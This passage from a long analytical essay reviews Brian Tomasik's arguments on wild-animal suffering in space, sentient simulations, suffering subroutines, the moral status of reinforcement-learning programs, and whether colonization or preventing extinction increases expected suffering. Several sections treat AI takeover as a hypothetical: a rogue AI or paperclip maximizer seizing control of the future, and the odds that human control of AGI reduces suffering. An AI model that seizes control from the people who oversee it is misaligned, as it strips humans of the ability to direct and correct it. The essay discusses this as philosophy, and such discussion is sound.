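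Others might defend seeding by claiming that wild animals enjoy more than they suffer. The author answers that this is too low a standard for creating someone who can't consent and has no easy way out. The author adds that people disagree about how much pleasure makes up for agony, and that the evidence for a positive balance is weak. The last point is fair, but the evidence for a negative balance is weak too, as Groff and Ng found when they corrected Ng's proof. The author also cites evidence that punishment guides behaviour more effectively than reward, and infers that evolution on a new planet would probably produce suffering again. This is a reason to expect some suffering, but it doesn't show that the suffering would exceed the pleasure.

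The manuscript's argument therefore relies heavily on caution. People who decide not to seed a planet can change their minds later, while a biosphere that has taken hold may be almost impossible to remove. Sivula argues similarly, in a passage quoted in *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, that it could be "wrong or reckless" to risk vast suffering for a merely plausible good. Bostrom's calculations suggest that little would be lost by waiting even a thousand years. But seeding later is possible only if someone is still able to do it, so a person who shares Mautner's values and expects civilization to collapse soon has a reason to hurry.

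Caution also matters less to people who think life's intrinsic value outweighs the suffering. The author finds it presumptuous to bring animals into hard lives for the sake of something they will never experience, and notes that nobody seems to have defended doing so while openly acknowledging the suffering. That makes the position unattractive but doesn't refute it. The author leaves open whether benefits to humans could justify creating a new biosphere.

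### Overtaken by machines

Tomasik doubted that biological life would make up much of the future. Giving Mars a full biosphere might take thousands of years, and he noted that many experts expected artificial intelligence to surpass human intelligence within a few centuries. He thought a civilization advanced enough to spread microbes across the galaxy would probably also send out self-replicating spacecraft. Machines don't need breathable air, so their makers would have little practical reason to terraform planets. He made exceptions for unforeseen technical problems and for settlers with a strong attachment to biological life.

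If he was right, campaigners who prevented terraforming would remove only a small part of the suffering he feared. Their work would still matter if digital minds can't suffer, as Pearce believes, or if people chose to fill the galaxy with forests and animals even though machines could use the planets more efficiently. Tomasik thought that even if biological life disappeared, people who missed nature might build virtual landscapes and, for realism, give the animals in them digital brains detailed enough to feel being eaten.

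## Simulated minds and suffering subroutines, 2009–2014

Tomasik's concern about virtual wildlife was part of a larger worry that computers might one day run far more minds than living planets could support. He distinguished two kinds of these minds that might suffer. "Sentient simulations" are deliberate models of people or animals, accurate enough to be conscious. "Suffering subroutines" are parts of a larger computer process that do some useful job and might suffer while doing it. He explains both terms in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), a conversation he wrote between himself and a sceptic called Alice.

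Tomasik learned from Carl Shulman in 2009 that subroutines might matter morally, and he credited Shulman with the idea in December 2011, in his first sketch of bad futures. Tomasik coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" in a Felicifia post that year because it alliterated with "sentient simulations".

### The energy argument

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ of them, and plants and other photosynthetic organisms store roughly 10¹⁴, or one part in four trillion of the Sun's output. Almost every animal on Earth lives on that stored energy. Tomasik argues from this gap that a civilization computing with starlight would probably multiply suffering.

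Suppose a civilization collects a trillion times as much energy as life on Earth uses, and its computers get as much mental activity from each unit of energy as animals do. The computers would then contain more suffering than life on Earth does, unless their mental activity involved, on average, less than a trillionth as much suffering as the same amount of animal mental activity. If the computers were a thousand times less efficient, the threshold would be a billionth. The conclusion can therefore hold even if the engineering estimates are far off, but it fails if computers can't feel anything.

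The argument isn't in the versions of the essay that Tomasik posted between December 2011 and March 2013. In those versions, he assumed that future people would have astronomical computing power, as Bostrom had calculated.

Plentiful energy alone doesn't favour computers over living bodies. Bostrom points out in *How big is the cosmic endowment?* that people could live in rotating space habitats as well as on planets, which would raise the possible biological population by many orders of magnitude. He still expects digital minds to outnumber biological people by many orders of magnitude. *Digital minds are most of what matters*, a later EA Forum post, gives a practical reason. Organisms need a stable habitat, which takes a lot of resources to build, whereas a civilization could turn raw materials in space into computers more directly.

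The numbers grow again if small minds count. Tomasik noted that a fruit fly has about a millionth as many neurons as a person, so he guessed that simulating one might take 10¹¹ operations per second instead of the 10¹⁷ Bostrom estimated for a human brain. A computer that used a whole star's energy could then simulate 10³¹ flies, compared with about 10¹⁹ insects on Earth. He thought he might have to divide the larger figure by ten billion or more, because people may never build such computers, may run nothing sentient on them, or may be unable to influence what happens. Dividing by ten billion would still leave a hundred times as many simulated flies as there are insects on Earth.

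### What the computers might simulate

A superintelligent AI that wanted to know what kinds of aliens exist might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets. Scientists might also simulate organisms that never evolved, to explore what minds are possible. If these simulations were faithful, most of the animals in them would die soon after birth, as they do in nature. But the simulations would involve suffering only if they modelled the animals' nervous systems in detail. Ecologists can already predict the numbers of foxes and rabbits with a pair of equations, which involve no suffering. A researcher with a limited budget would presumably use the crudest model that answered the question, though questions about how minds evolve might require a detailed one.

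Humanity's descendants would run most simulations of human history, out of curiosity about the past. Tomasik's 2011 sketch mentions torture chambers, death camps and billions of people with mental illnesses. An accurate simulation would have to include them, and if the simulated people were conscious, each new run would repeat their suffering.

People might also run simulations for pleasure, such as virtual pets or a virtual savannah, and sadists might simulate victims. Tomasik thought humans were probably more compassionate than the average alien civilization, but also more likely to simulate minds that can suffer, since people are most interested in minds like their own. He compared humans with a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would not simulate lions and zebras for pleasure, but it would still need science, so it might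 experiment on simulated animals without any concern for them.

The 2019 copy of the essay adds a discussion of simulated opponents. Some game-playing programs choose a move by playing out many continuations and seeing which first moves tend to end in victory. The soldiers in such a game are little more than a few numbers. Tomasik suggests that an AI preparing for a real war would need to simulate battles in enough detail to predict them accurately. That might mean modelling fear and pain, since frightened or wounded soldiers fight differently. The AI would have no reason to be cruel, but it might run the battle millions of times and discard every version except the one it used. A statistical model of how armies behave might work just as well with less computation, in which case nobody in the simulation would suffer.

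### Would anyone choose to do this?

Pearce addresses the case of simulated history in one of HedWeb's undated replies to objections. He doubts that simulated people would be conscious, "any more than computationally simulated hurricanes feel wet". He thinks a digital copy of a brain might leave out whatever makes the original feel, because carbon has a unique chemistry. He also argues that behaviour is no guide to consciousness, since computers already beat the world champion at chess without any hint of it.

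In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) compares using the brain's biology to explain consciousness to using God to explain gaps in science. He argues that the chemistry of neurons doesn't explain why people are puzzled by their own consciousness, and that a machine running the same algorithms would report the same puzzlement. This is a fair objection to the biological explanation, but it doesn't show that the machine would feel anything, since Pearce could also expect an unconscious copy to produce the same words.

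Even if simulations could be conscious, Pearce thinks it inconceivable that advanced descendants would make them suffer. He argues that the harmless-sounding phrase "running an ancestor-simulation" describes an act that would include recreating Auschwitz, and that the same computing power could run a paradise instead. He also expects greater intelligence to include greater empathy, so anyone able to simulate a witch-burning would understand the victim's pain too well to do it.

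Tomasik doubted that intelligence leads to kindness. He observed that many brilliant people eat meat although they know how farm animals live. Pearce's argument also applies best to people who would deliberately recreate the past. It is less reassuring about an AI that simulates a war to help win a real one, and hardly reassuring at all about subroutines, which might suffer even if no one meant to create a mind.

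### Alice's questions

In the dialogue, Alice asks why the parts of a superintelligent AI shouldn't be "dumb components of an unfeeling system". Brian answers that sentience evolved on Earth, perhaps more than once, so it may be a useful way to process information. Alice replies that animals compete with one another, whereas an AI's components would all serve the same goal. Brian cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that parts of the human brain may compete too, and adds that consciousness may not require competition.

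His main argument uses global workspace theory, which explains consciousness as a kind of broadcast. Many unconscious parts of the brain process information at the same time and form coalitions that compete for attention. The brain broadcasts the winning coalition's information to all its other parts, which use it to update memories and choose actions. According to LIDA, a computer model based on the theory, this happens about ten times a second. The dialogue suggests that if this broadcast is consciousness, something similar happens when editors choose a story for the evening news or a stock exchange announces a price to thousands of trading programs.

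An AI studying string theory might divide its computing power among competing research teams. Teams with good findings would get more power, much as human scientists get grants. Small discoveries would act as rewards for continuing the same work. The designer might be able to motivate the teams with pleasure, like Pearce's gradients of bliss, or with temporary relief from discomfort. If both designs worked equally well, even slight concern for the teams could prevent a great deal of suffering. In a later addition, Tomasik says that such workers would presumably enjoy their tasks because designers would build them to want to do that work, whereas people dislike exertion because their ancestors needed to save energy.

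Shulman made a related objection in a comment on the dialogue. He preferred the phrase "sentient subroutines" and said there could be "smiling happy subroutines too". The mere possibility of sentient subroutines therefore gives someone who counts happiness no general reason to expect a worse world. A classical utilitarian would need to know why the bad ones should outnumber or outweigh the good ones, which the dialogue doesn't explain.

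Alice also suggests that mathematics might make agent-like subroutines unnecessary. If an AI knows the payoff and probability of every outcome, it can calculate the best plan without a learner that makes mistakes. Brian grants that this might sometimes work but expects many problems to be too specific and dependent on data. An AI would also need supervisors to coordinate physical work, such as building colonies around other stars.

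The argument is weakest where it extends the theory to the stock exchange, because evidence that people are conscious of what their brains broadcast isn't evidence that every broadcast is conscious. Stan Franklin, one of the managers of the LIDA project, called an earlier version of his system "functionally conscious" but not phenomenally conscious, meaning that it performed the functions of consciousness without feeling anything. Tomasik rejects the distinction, but when Alice asks whether news reports and stock exchanges really are conscious, Brian says he doesn't know.

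Counting these minds is difficult too. A company contains departments, which contain workers, whose brains contain coalitions of neurons. If each level has some consciousness of its own, the same activity could count several times. Brian leaves the problem to "our more intelligent descendants", so the dialogue gives no basis for estimating how much subroutines might add to total suffering.

### How a program learns from reward

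In a 2014 paper, Tomasik asked whether some existing programs matter morally. He focused on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numbers as rewards and learns which actions bring the largest total. Programmers had tried the method on backgammon, lift scheduling and stock trading.

In the version that most resembles animal learning, the program keeps a prediction *V*(*s*) of how much reward will follow from each situation *s*. When it moves from *s* to a new situation *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, it calculates a prediction error:

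*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

The number *γ*, often about 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. A positive error means things went better than expected, so the program raises its prediction for *s* and becomes more likely to repeat the action. A negative error has the opposite effect.

Suppose a bell rings at random times and food worth 10 always follows. To keep the numbers round, let *γ* be 1.

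| | Error when the bell rings | Error when the food is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, food arrives | 0 | +10 |
| After learning, food arrives | +10 | 0 |
| After learning, no food arrives | +10 | −10 |

Brief bursts of dopamine in an animal's midbrain follow a similar pattern. At first they occur when the unexpected food arrives, but once the animal has learned what the bell means, they occur when it rings. Tomasik calls the match with the prediction error precise. The earlier version of the paper, on Reducing Suffering, quotes a more cautious review, according to which only a few dopamine neurons produce error signals that fit the theory.

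The table also shows why learning isn't the same as pleasure. A trained animal presumably still enjoys the food, although the error at that moment is zero. Tomasik suggests that pleasure corresponds to the reward *r* and learning to *δ*. "Wanting" is separate from both, since addicts can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. People who took the welfare of learning programs seriously disagreed about which number measured it. In 2015 Mayank Daswani, who had commented on a draft of the paper, and Jan Leike proposed *δ* as the definition of happiness for these programs, in a paper that Pablo lists in *People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners*. On their definition, the trained animal would be happy when the bell rang and feel nothing special about the food.

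Tomasik had earlier been extremely doubtful that reinforcement learning raised any ethical concern yet, because he thought the programs learned without feeling their rewards. By 2014 he agreed that the reward number was at most a crude beginning of an emotion, but argued that it still counted for something. His argument has four steps:

1. Sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many operations relevant to wellbeing a mind runs and how complex they are.
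2. Learning programs carry out simplified versions of important operations in animal brains.
3. Those operations are relevant to how well the animal's life goes.
4. Learning programs therefore deserve a very small amount of moral consideration.

### Is the pole-balancer suffering?

One standard exercise is to balance a pole on a moving cart. In Reducing Suffering's example, the program gets 0 while the pole is almost upright and the cart is near the centre, −1 when the pole wobbles or the cart strays, and −1,000 when the pole falls or the cart goes too far. Tomasik retells this as a story about a scientist who punishes a small creature each time the pole on its back tips, and says this would be an outrage if the creature were alive.

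But negative rewards may not indicate suffering. In a run of three steps, the pole might wobble and recover, with rewards of 0, −1 and 0, or it might fall, with rewards of 0, −1 and −1,000. The totals are −1 and −1,001. Adding 1,001 to every reward makes all of them positive and changes the totals to 3,002 and 2,002. Recovering still earns 1,000 more than falling, so the best strategy for a run of fixed length stays the same. As Tomasik says, it seems absurd that this change could turn suffering into happiness.

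Pearce had used the same arithmetic to defend gradients of bliss. Tomasik quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who drew the opposite conclusion. Schubert argued that if a robot still yelled for help when injured, changing its numbers would not seem to have removed its pain. Pearce can reply that he wants to change how people feel, not how anyone labels their feelings. For a simple program, however, the reward numbers are the only evidence. Multiplying them all by ten wouldn't change the best strategy either, so they can't show how intense a program's suffering would be.

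Tomasik considers other ways to tell pain from pleasure. A being might be suffering if it would rather end its life than continue, but Tomasik says pain and pleasure would still feel different to him if he knew exactly when he would die. Pain might be what a being tries to avoid and pleasure what it seeks, but seeking an upright pole is the same as avoiding a fallen one. Animals may have separate brain systems, with dopamine signalling reward and serotonin signalling punishment, whereas ordinary learning programs combine both in one number.

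He leaves the pole-balancer's case open and advises caution about running vast numbers of learning programs, even if they receive only positive rewards. Following the "three Rs" of animal research, he advises programmers to replace reinforcement learning where other methods work, reduce the number of learners, and refine the methods, for example by using rewards instead of punishments. That last suggestion is hard to justify if it changes only the signs of the reward numbers. He also suggests limiting how much a game character learns after training, which would at least change what the program does.

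### An insect on a laptop

Tomasik estimates the learning programs' importance by comparing them with fruit flies. A fly has 100,000 neurons and can feed, mate and escape danger, so he supposes that each of its learning updates matters thousands of times more than a program's, though he admits he made that number up. A computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one, so the two factors roughly cancel. The programs on a graduate student's laptop might therefore matter about as much as one insect.

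In 2014, Tomasik considered reinforcement-learning programs a low priority because insects vastly outnumbered graduate students studying AI. He expected the programs to become more important as companies used them in robots, factories and games. One team had already trained a character in a shooting game with a penalty of 1 for dying and 0.000002 for being wounded. Players might come to pity such characters, but Tomasik worried more about programs without faces that ran unseen in data centres.

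### Where does consciousness begin?

The laptop estimate depends on the claim that consciousness has no sharp boundary. Tomasik thinks "conscious" is a word people apply to physical processes that resemble their own minds, much as they see faces in clouds. No exact point separates a plank on legs from a table, and he doubts that one separates an unconscious brain from a conscious one. If one did, at some point in evolution two completely unconscious parents would have had a conscious child with almost the same brain as theirs.

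This is a good reason to doubt that consciousness appeared all at once, but a gradual scale can still have a zero, just as some people have no money. A mouse may be less conscious than a person, but that doesn't show that a pole-balancing program is conscious at all. To argue that it is, Tomasik has to rely on similarities between programs and brains, which are weakest where feelings are concerned.

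Tomasik replies separately to people who believe that a thing either is conscious or isn't. He applies the expected-value reasoning he used for insects, so that a tiny chance of mattering counts the same as mattering a tiny amount. The two views still differ in practice, because a million programs that each have a millionth of a person's sentience add up to one person, but if there is a one-in-a-million chance that such programs are conscious, the total is most likely zero, however many programs people run. He acknowledges that on the all-or-nothing view, science might eventually settle that the programs don't suffer.

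In *What If They Need To Suffer?* (Metzinger, 2015), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger asked whether an artificial mind must suffer to think well or whether suffering is an accident of human evolution. He proposed four conditions for suffering, which are that a being must be conscious, recognize the suffering as its own, find the experience bad, and be unable to doubt it. A pole-balancer would fail at least the second. In a reply added to the dialogue, Tomasik said that a flood of bad feeling can be suffering even if the sufferer doesn't think of it as "mine". A person who isn't sure whether a foot hurts may also be in pain.

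Another objection is that human brains contain many parts as complex as these programs, yet people don't notice those parts suffering. Tomasik replies that such parts may be conscious on their own but unable to tell the rest of the brain. He mentions midazolam, a sedative that blocks memory. German doctors reported that patients given it during endoscopies sometimes moaned or screamed, though most remembered nothing. That is strong evidence that unremembered pain can matter. But the patients' brains were mostly working as usual, so the reports are little evidence of whether a small part of a brain, or a small program, can feel pain by itself.

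The hardest objection to Tomasik's view is that it seems to extend moral concern to almost everything. Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines?* describes humans as one kind of subroutine and says that all subroutines take in inputs, compute and return outputs, which a pocket calculator also does. In the 2014 paper, Tomasik extends some concern to thermostats and route planners, and even considers proteins, which fold into the shape that minimizes their energy. He answers that the weight of each may be "exceedingly minuscule". But there are so many proteins that together they could still outweigh all animals, unless the weights shrink faster than the numbers grow. In the 2019 copy of his essay on future suffering, he gives perhaps a 10 percent chance that, after enough reflection, he would see suffering in a significant part of all physical processes.

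Some of this work attracted interest outside Tomasik's circle. In October 2016 a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, interviewed him about which beings are conscious (*A conversation with Brian Tomasik*, 2016). The scientific question was still open a decade later. In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas (2025) uses mathematics inspired by reinforcement learning to work out how designers might weigh the quality of an AI system's experiences alongside its performance. He assumes that some AI systems might have experiences, but says that whether any do is speculative.

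Reinforcement learning has become a routine part of training commercial AI systems, as Tomasik expected. He also wrote in 2014 that he would care about a robot that could discuss philosophy with him and share its dreams and fears. That example is harder to use now that language models can hold such conversations, because they learned from human writing and could produce the words without the feelings. Tomasik had warned in the same paper that programmers can build a simple machine to pass almost any single test of consciousness. He recommended using many tests and checking whether the machine's algorithms resemble the brain's, which a conversation alone can't reveal.

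## Counting astronomical suffering instead of astronomical waste, 2011–2013

Robert Wiblin, an early effective altruist, had asked for examples of futures that would contain a great deal of suffering. Tomasik answered on Felicifia on 13 December 2011 with three: wildlife spread across the galaxy, sentient simulations, and suffering subroutines. He offered them to "jump-start the imagination", without claiming that they were the most likely outcomes, and asked readers what they would add.

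The 2011 post drew no conclusion about human extinction. On 5 and 6 December 2012, Tomasik added passages arguing that preventing extinction might be bad, and on 24 March 2013 he explained why he expected space colonization to increase suffering. His essay on astronomical future suffering grew out of these additions. The current version still covers the 2011 scenarios in their original order, followed by "black swans", possibilities nobody has thought of yet.

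Tomasik's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If humanity avoids extinction, its descendants may settle space and acquire vast amounts of energy and computing power.
2. Humane values may not control what they do with it.
3. If uncaring forces take over, they will create suffering whenever that is useful to them.
4. If humane values do prevail, colonization will still probably cause more suffering than it prevents.
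5. Preventing extinction therefore probably increases the expected amount of suffering.
6. People who care much more about suffering than about happiness should try to make the future less cruel, and leave its likelihood alone.

### The premise with the opposite sign

Tomasik accepted nearly all of Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste. If *p* is the probability of colonization, *N* the number of minds it would produce, and *v* the average value of their lives, both men take the expected value of the future to be

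*p* × *N* × *v*.

Bostrom assumes that *v* is positive. Tomasik agrees that *N* is enormous but thinks *v* is probably negative, so every increase in *p* makes the expected future worse.

Bostrom's comparison between probability and speed still holds if the future lives are counted as bad instead of good. On his figures, a change of one percentage point in *p*, the probability of colonization, matters as much as a delay of at least ten million years. Someone who thinks the lives would be bad should therefore see only a slight benefit in delaying colonization by a few decades, and care far more about whether it happens and what it is like.

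A calculation in the Felicifia thread *Existential risk reduction cost effectiveness* depends heavily on the sign of *v*. It starts from Jason Matheny's estimate that searching for dangerous asteroids yields 0.4 happy life-years per dollar. It then multiplies by 10¹⁸ to allow for a settled supercluster, and by 0.01 for the probability of a happy colonization, to get 4 × 10¹⁵ happy life-years per dollar. The thread compares this with Alan Dawrst's estimate of 0.55 to 25 for a dollar given to Vegan Outreach. The calculation has no term for an unhappy colonization. If an unhappy colonization would be as bad as a happy one would be good, the dollar achieves nothing on balance when both are 1 percent likely, and produces a net 4 × 10¹⁵ unhappy life-years if the unhappy one is 2 percent likely.

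How easily *v* becomes negative depends on the exchange rate between happiness and suffering. For a classical utilitarian, *v* is negative only if there is more suffering than happiness. Tomasik wrote in December 2012 that he would want thousands of years of happy life before agreeing to one minute of burning at the stake, so for him a little suffering in a mostly happy civilization is enough to make *v* negative. For a strict negative utilitarian, no populated future can have a positive *v*, and colonization is worth supporting only if it prevents more suffering elsewhere than it causes. Tomasik makes this comparison in most of the essay.

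### Losing control of the future

Tomasik based his doubts about human control on Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Bostrom imagines people scanning their brains and running them on computers as "uploads". An upload can copy itself almost instantly, so the population might double within days and drive the average income down to subsistence. Competition would then favour whoever worked most efficiently.

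In one of his scenarios, uploads hire specialized modules to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make their personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, gradually lose out. The economy ends up rich and sophisticated, but no conscious being is left to enjoy it. In the other scenario, the workers are still conscious, but they have no time for humour, love or games because they must compete with workers who do without them.

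Bostrom thinks only a singleton could prevent such outcomes if evolution tends towards them. A single country could tax outsourcing and subsidize people who enjoy life, but rivals that did neither would outgrow it. He says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution does tend that way.

In December 2012 Tomasik was much more confident, writing that if humans survived, "the most likely scenario" was that Darwinian forces would outcompete them. In the current copy he says only that the probability that human values are realized "may not be very large", which is closer to what Bostrom's paper supports.

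Bostrom's scenarios are also bad for a different reason from Tomasik's. Bostrom regrets the loss of everything that makes life valuable, but a strict negative utilitarian would not object to an economy without conscious beings. Tomasik adds suffering by supposing that the winners would run sentient simulations, use suffering subroutines and fight wars. If the winners never created a mind that could suffer, losing control to them would be good on his view.

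Tomasik disagreed with people who expected a superintelligent machine to discover the moral truth and act on it. He doubted that there was any such truth, and he thought that even if there were, a machine could know it without caring about it.

### Ways to help and ways to harm

To judge a future in which humans keep control, Tomasik looked for ways that colonization might reduce suffering and paired each with a way that it might increase suffering.

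| Colonization might reduce suffering by | Colonization might increase suffering by |
|---|---|
| rescuing wild animals on other planets | bringing wild animals to lifeless planets |
| persuading aliens to treat simulated minds better | running simulations of minds like our own |
| helping aliens redesign their suffering subroutines | using suffering subroutines in our own computers |
| leading to an unforeseen way of preventing suffering | leading to an unforeseen way of creating it |

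The possible benefits in the first three rows all require aliens, which nobody has found, whereas the harms require only human descendants, who will certainly exist if colonization happens. This difference is the best support for Tomasik's pessimism, and it holds whether or not one accepts his particular scenarios.

He also expected unforeseen discoveries to do more harm than good. Most people want more life and consciousness, so he thought they would usually use a new source of power to create minds. The current copy allows for exceptions. For example, most people would presumably agree to change a routine physical process if scientists found that it involved suffering and could easily change it.

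The table matches possibilities but doesn't show how much suffering each involves. A single successful negotiation with a very cruel alien civilization could prevent more suffering than humans ever caused. Tomasik could not estimate how likely that was, and noted only that the aliens might not exist.

### If aliens would come instead

If humans don't colonize space, aliens may do so later, and they may be crueller. Some time after March 2013, Tomasik added a calculation about this to the essay. He supposes that colonization guided by human values would be worth −0.5, and colonization by random aliens −1. If *P* is the probability that aliens would colonize this region of space if humans did not, then the expected value of humans staying out is −*P*. Human colonization is therefore the lesser evil when *P* is above 0.5.

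But human values may not guide the colonization that starts on Earth. Let *Q* be the probability that uncaring forces take control of it and make it as bad as the aliens' would be. Tomasik sets *Q* at 0.5, which he suspects is too low because dominant powers on Earth have changed so often. The expected value of colonization from Earth is then

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75,

so it is better than leaving the stars alone only if *P* is above 0.75. With *Q* at 0.8, *P* would have to be above 0.9.

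The uncaring force might be a rogue AI, which could be better or worse than random aliens. Let *H* be the value of colonization by such an AI, and suppose that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. Colonization from Earth is now worth 0.5*H* − 0.25. Colonization by aliens, if it happens, is worth 0.5*H* − 0.5. Earth's is better when

0.5*H* − 0.25 > *P* × (0.5*H* − 0.5).

Doubling both sides and dividing by *H* − 1, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

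*P* > (*H* − 0.5) / (*H* − 1).

| Value of colonization by a rogue AI (*H*) | Colonization from Earth | Colonization by aliens, if they come | *P* must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no suffering) | −0.25 | −0.5 | 50 percent |
| −1 (as bad as random aliens) | −0.75 | −1 | 75 percent |
| −3 (three times as bad) | −1.75 | −2 | 87.5 percent |

The threshold rises as rogue AI gets worse because humans and aliens are equally likely to create one. When *H* is −3, human kindness improves the expected result only from −2 to −1.75, which is worth having only if the aliens are almost certain to come.

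Tomasik finds it hard to believe that *P* exceeds 75 percent. The galaxy is old enough for aliens to have crossed it many times, yet nobody has seen them, so spacefaring civilizations may be extremely rare. But he also mentions an argument that future colonizers are quite likely.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed value of −0.5. With *Q* at 0.5 and *H* at −1, the threshold falls to 55 percent if people who kept control would cause a tenth as much suffering as random aliens. If those people would instead prevent as much suffering as random aliens cause, then with the same values colonization from Earth breaks even on average and is better than any risk of alien colonization. But Tomasik notes that humans might create more minds like ours, and so more suffering, than aliens would. If human colonization were worse than −1 even with humane values in charge, no value of *P* would justify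 it when *H* is −1.

*P* should also depend on how much of the region the aliens would get. If they were 90 percent likely to arrive but would come too late to use half of the energy, *P* should be about 45 percent. This adjustment strengthens Tomasik's case, although he doesn't discuss it. He says the number of assumptions in the calculation is a main reason he is still unsure whether colonization from Earth would be bad.

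### Decisions that aliens might share

In March 2013 Tomasik gave another reason not to colonize space, based on the idea that similar minds make similar choices. People who follow evidential decision theory judge an act partly by what it indicates about the rest of the world. If some aliens think as we do, a human decision to stay home is evidence that those aliens will too. Followers of timeless decision theory reach a similar conclusion because they treat their choice as determining what every sufficiently similar mind chooses.

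The same reasoning could favour colonization, because if humans policed cruel aliens, that would be evidence that other civilizations were doing so too. Tomasik thought this effect was smaller, because many civilizations might be similar enough to ours to share a decision to stay at home, but few would be similar enough to also colonize space and then force others to reduce suffering. He tentatively concluded that correlated decisions made the possible harm of colonization count for more.

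In the current copy, Tomasik has cut this to a short paragraph at the end of the alien calculation and dropped the comparison with policing. He now calls the point "probably pretty weak" because decisions on different planets are probably only slightly correlated. But the point is weak only if the correlations are small in proportion to the number of civilizations. If a human decision to stay at home made each of a million civilizations 0.1 percentage points less likely to colonize, about a thousand fewer would do so.

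### Waiting and deciding later

People who are unsure whether space colonization would be good may want humanity to survive so that wiser descendants can decide. Those descendants could stay on Earth if they found that spreading into space would be terrible, but extinction would remove the choice. Defenders of extinction-risk work call this option value.

Tomasik objected that future people might not make the right choice. In March 2013 he predicted that if they discovered an enormous new source of computing power, most would use it to run many more minds, some of which would suffer terribly. They might know all the relevant facts and still choose to expand, because they weighed suffering against other goods differently than he did.

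The strength of the objection depends on how reliable the descendants would be. Suppose, as Tomasik did in a rough calculation that month, that colonization has a 70 percent chance of being bad and a 30 percent chance of being good, with values of −1 and +1. If people always colonize, the expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Now suppose that when colonization would be bad, people realize this in time and stay at home with probability *r*. The expected value becomes

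0.3 − 0.7 × (1 − *r*),

which is positive if *r* is above about 57 percent. That might be achievable. But if the bad futures are ten times as bad as the good ones are good, *r* has to be above about 96 percent. Everyone able to launch a colonizing probe would also have to hold back, which again seems to require a singleton.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also put little weight on option value in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, a later reply to arguments like Tomasik's. They argue that the people in charge would be least likely to stop in the futures where stopping would be most important. Their case for preventing extinction relies on other considerations.

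Tomasik recognizes one version of the argument that appeals to people who doubt their own values and want them corrected. Under Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Tomasik writes that people could then consider every moral argument ever made, and perhaps even experience extreme suffering under controlled conditions, before deciding how much it matters. But he considers such a future unlikely, because those who gain control usually do so through power, and the powerful have little practical need to care about the weak.

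He also thought that suffering reducers could not wait until they knew more. In the text of March 2013, he warned that within a few decades it might be too late to influence the outcome. For him, option value was therefore a reason to act early, since the chance to restrain colonization could disappear before anyone was sure they should restrain it.

### Would a paperclip maximizer be better?

In March 2013, Tomasik considered whether an AI that wanted only paperclips might be preferable to humans if human colonists would fill space with suffering minds. Such an AI would wipe out any suffering animals it found on other planets and replace them with metal. He answered that a generally intelligent AI would also want to do science, learn about other minds by simulating them and possibly fight rivals, all of which might involve suffering. The current copy of his essay adds that the AI would need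 robots to run its factories, which might be sentient, and that an AI without general intelligence probably couldn't cause human extinction.

This answer shows that an intelligent paperclip maximizer might cause some suffering, but not how much. Such an AI could finish most of its research early and spend the next billion years making paperclips with machinery that feels nothing. Humans might keep creating minds as long as they had energy, because they value minds for their own sake. The AI would be less compassionate than humans but might have much less use for beings that can suffer.

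In 2013 Tomasik said it wasn't obvious whether a paperclip maximizer or a "friendly" AI that served human values would be worse. In the current copy he adds that AIs with a goal of minimizing something, such as cancer or death, might cause less suffering than the others, since they could be satisfied once nothing was left that could get cancer or die. Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik later gave a 52 percent probability that human control over artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would lead to less expected suffering than a loss of control.

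The word "extinction" is also ambiguous here. An asteroid that killed everyone would make colonization from Earth much less likely, but an AI that killed everyone might colonize space itself. Preventing extinction by AI therefore changes who colonizes space, but not necessarily whether anyone does. The Center on Long-Term Risk later made the same point, that outcomes in which humans die out could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain. Tomasik's claim that preventing extinction increases suffering thus applies most directly to asteroids and other disasters that would leave nobody able to colonize space.

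*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, argues that the value of preventing extinction depends on how the extinction would happen. A disaster that killed all life on Earth would also end the suffering of wild animals, but one that killed only humans would not.

### Making the future better

In December 2012 Tomasik considered two alternatives to working on extinction risk. The first was to help create a singleton, Bostrom's remedy for runaway competition. But a singleton that served human values might run more simulations of animals and people than an indifferent AI would. Tomasik preferred the second, which was to improve human values so that, if people controlled the future, they would care more about wild animals and about artificial minds that don't look human.

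Expected suffering can be used to compare making space colonization less likely with making it less cruel. If colonization has probability *p* and would cause an amount of suffering *s*, the expected suffering is *p* × *s*. Cutting *p* by one percentage point prevents 0.01 × *s*. Making the future 2 percent less cruel prevents 0.02 × *p* × *s*, which is the same amount if *p* is 50 percent and more if *p* is higher. In March 2013 Tomasik made this comparison with much smaller changes, of about a millionth of a percent. He made up the figures as an illustration, so they don't show that anyone can make the future less cruel that easily.

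Tomasik thought that people who disagreed with him about suffering should also prefer to improve the future rather than reduce extinction risk. He gave the example of someone who wants "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, in *How to not support extinction-risk reduction* (Tomasik, 2013), a Felicifia thread he started on 21 March. For that person, the difference in value between a future with utilitronium and one without it might be a thousand times the difference between survival and extinction. He returned to the example in April in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk* (Tomasik, 2013).

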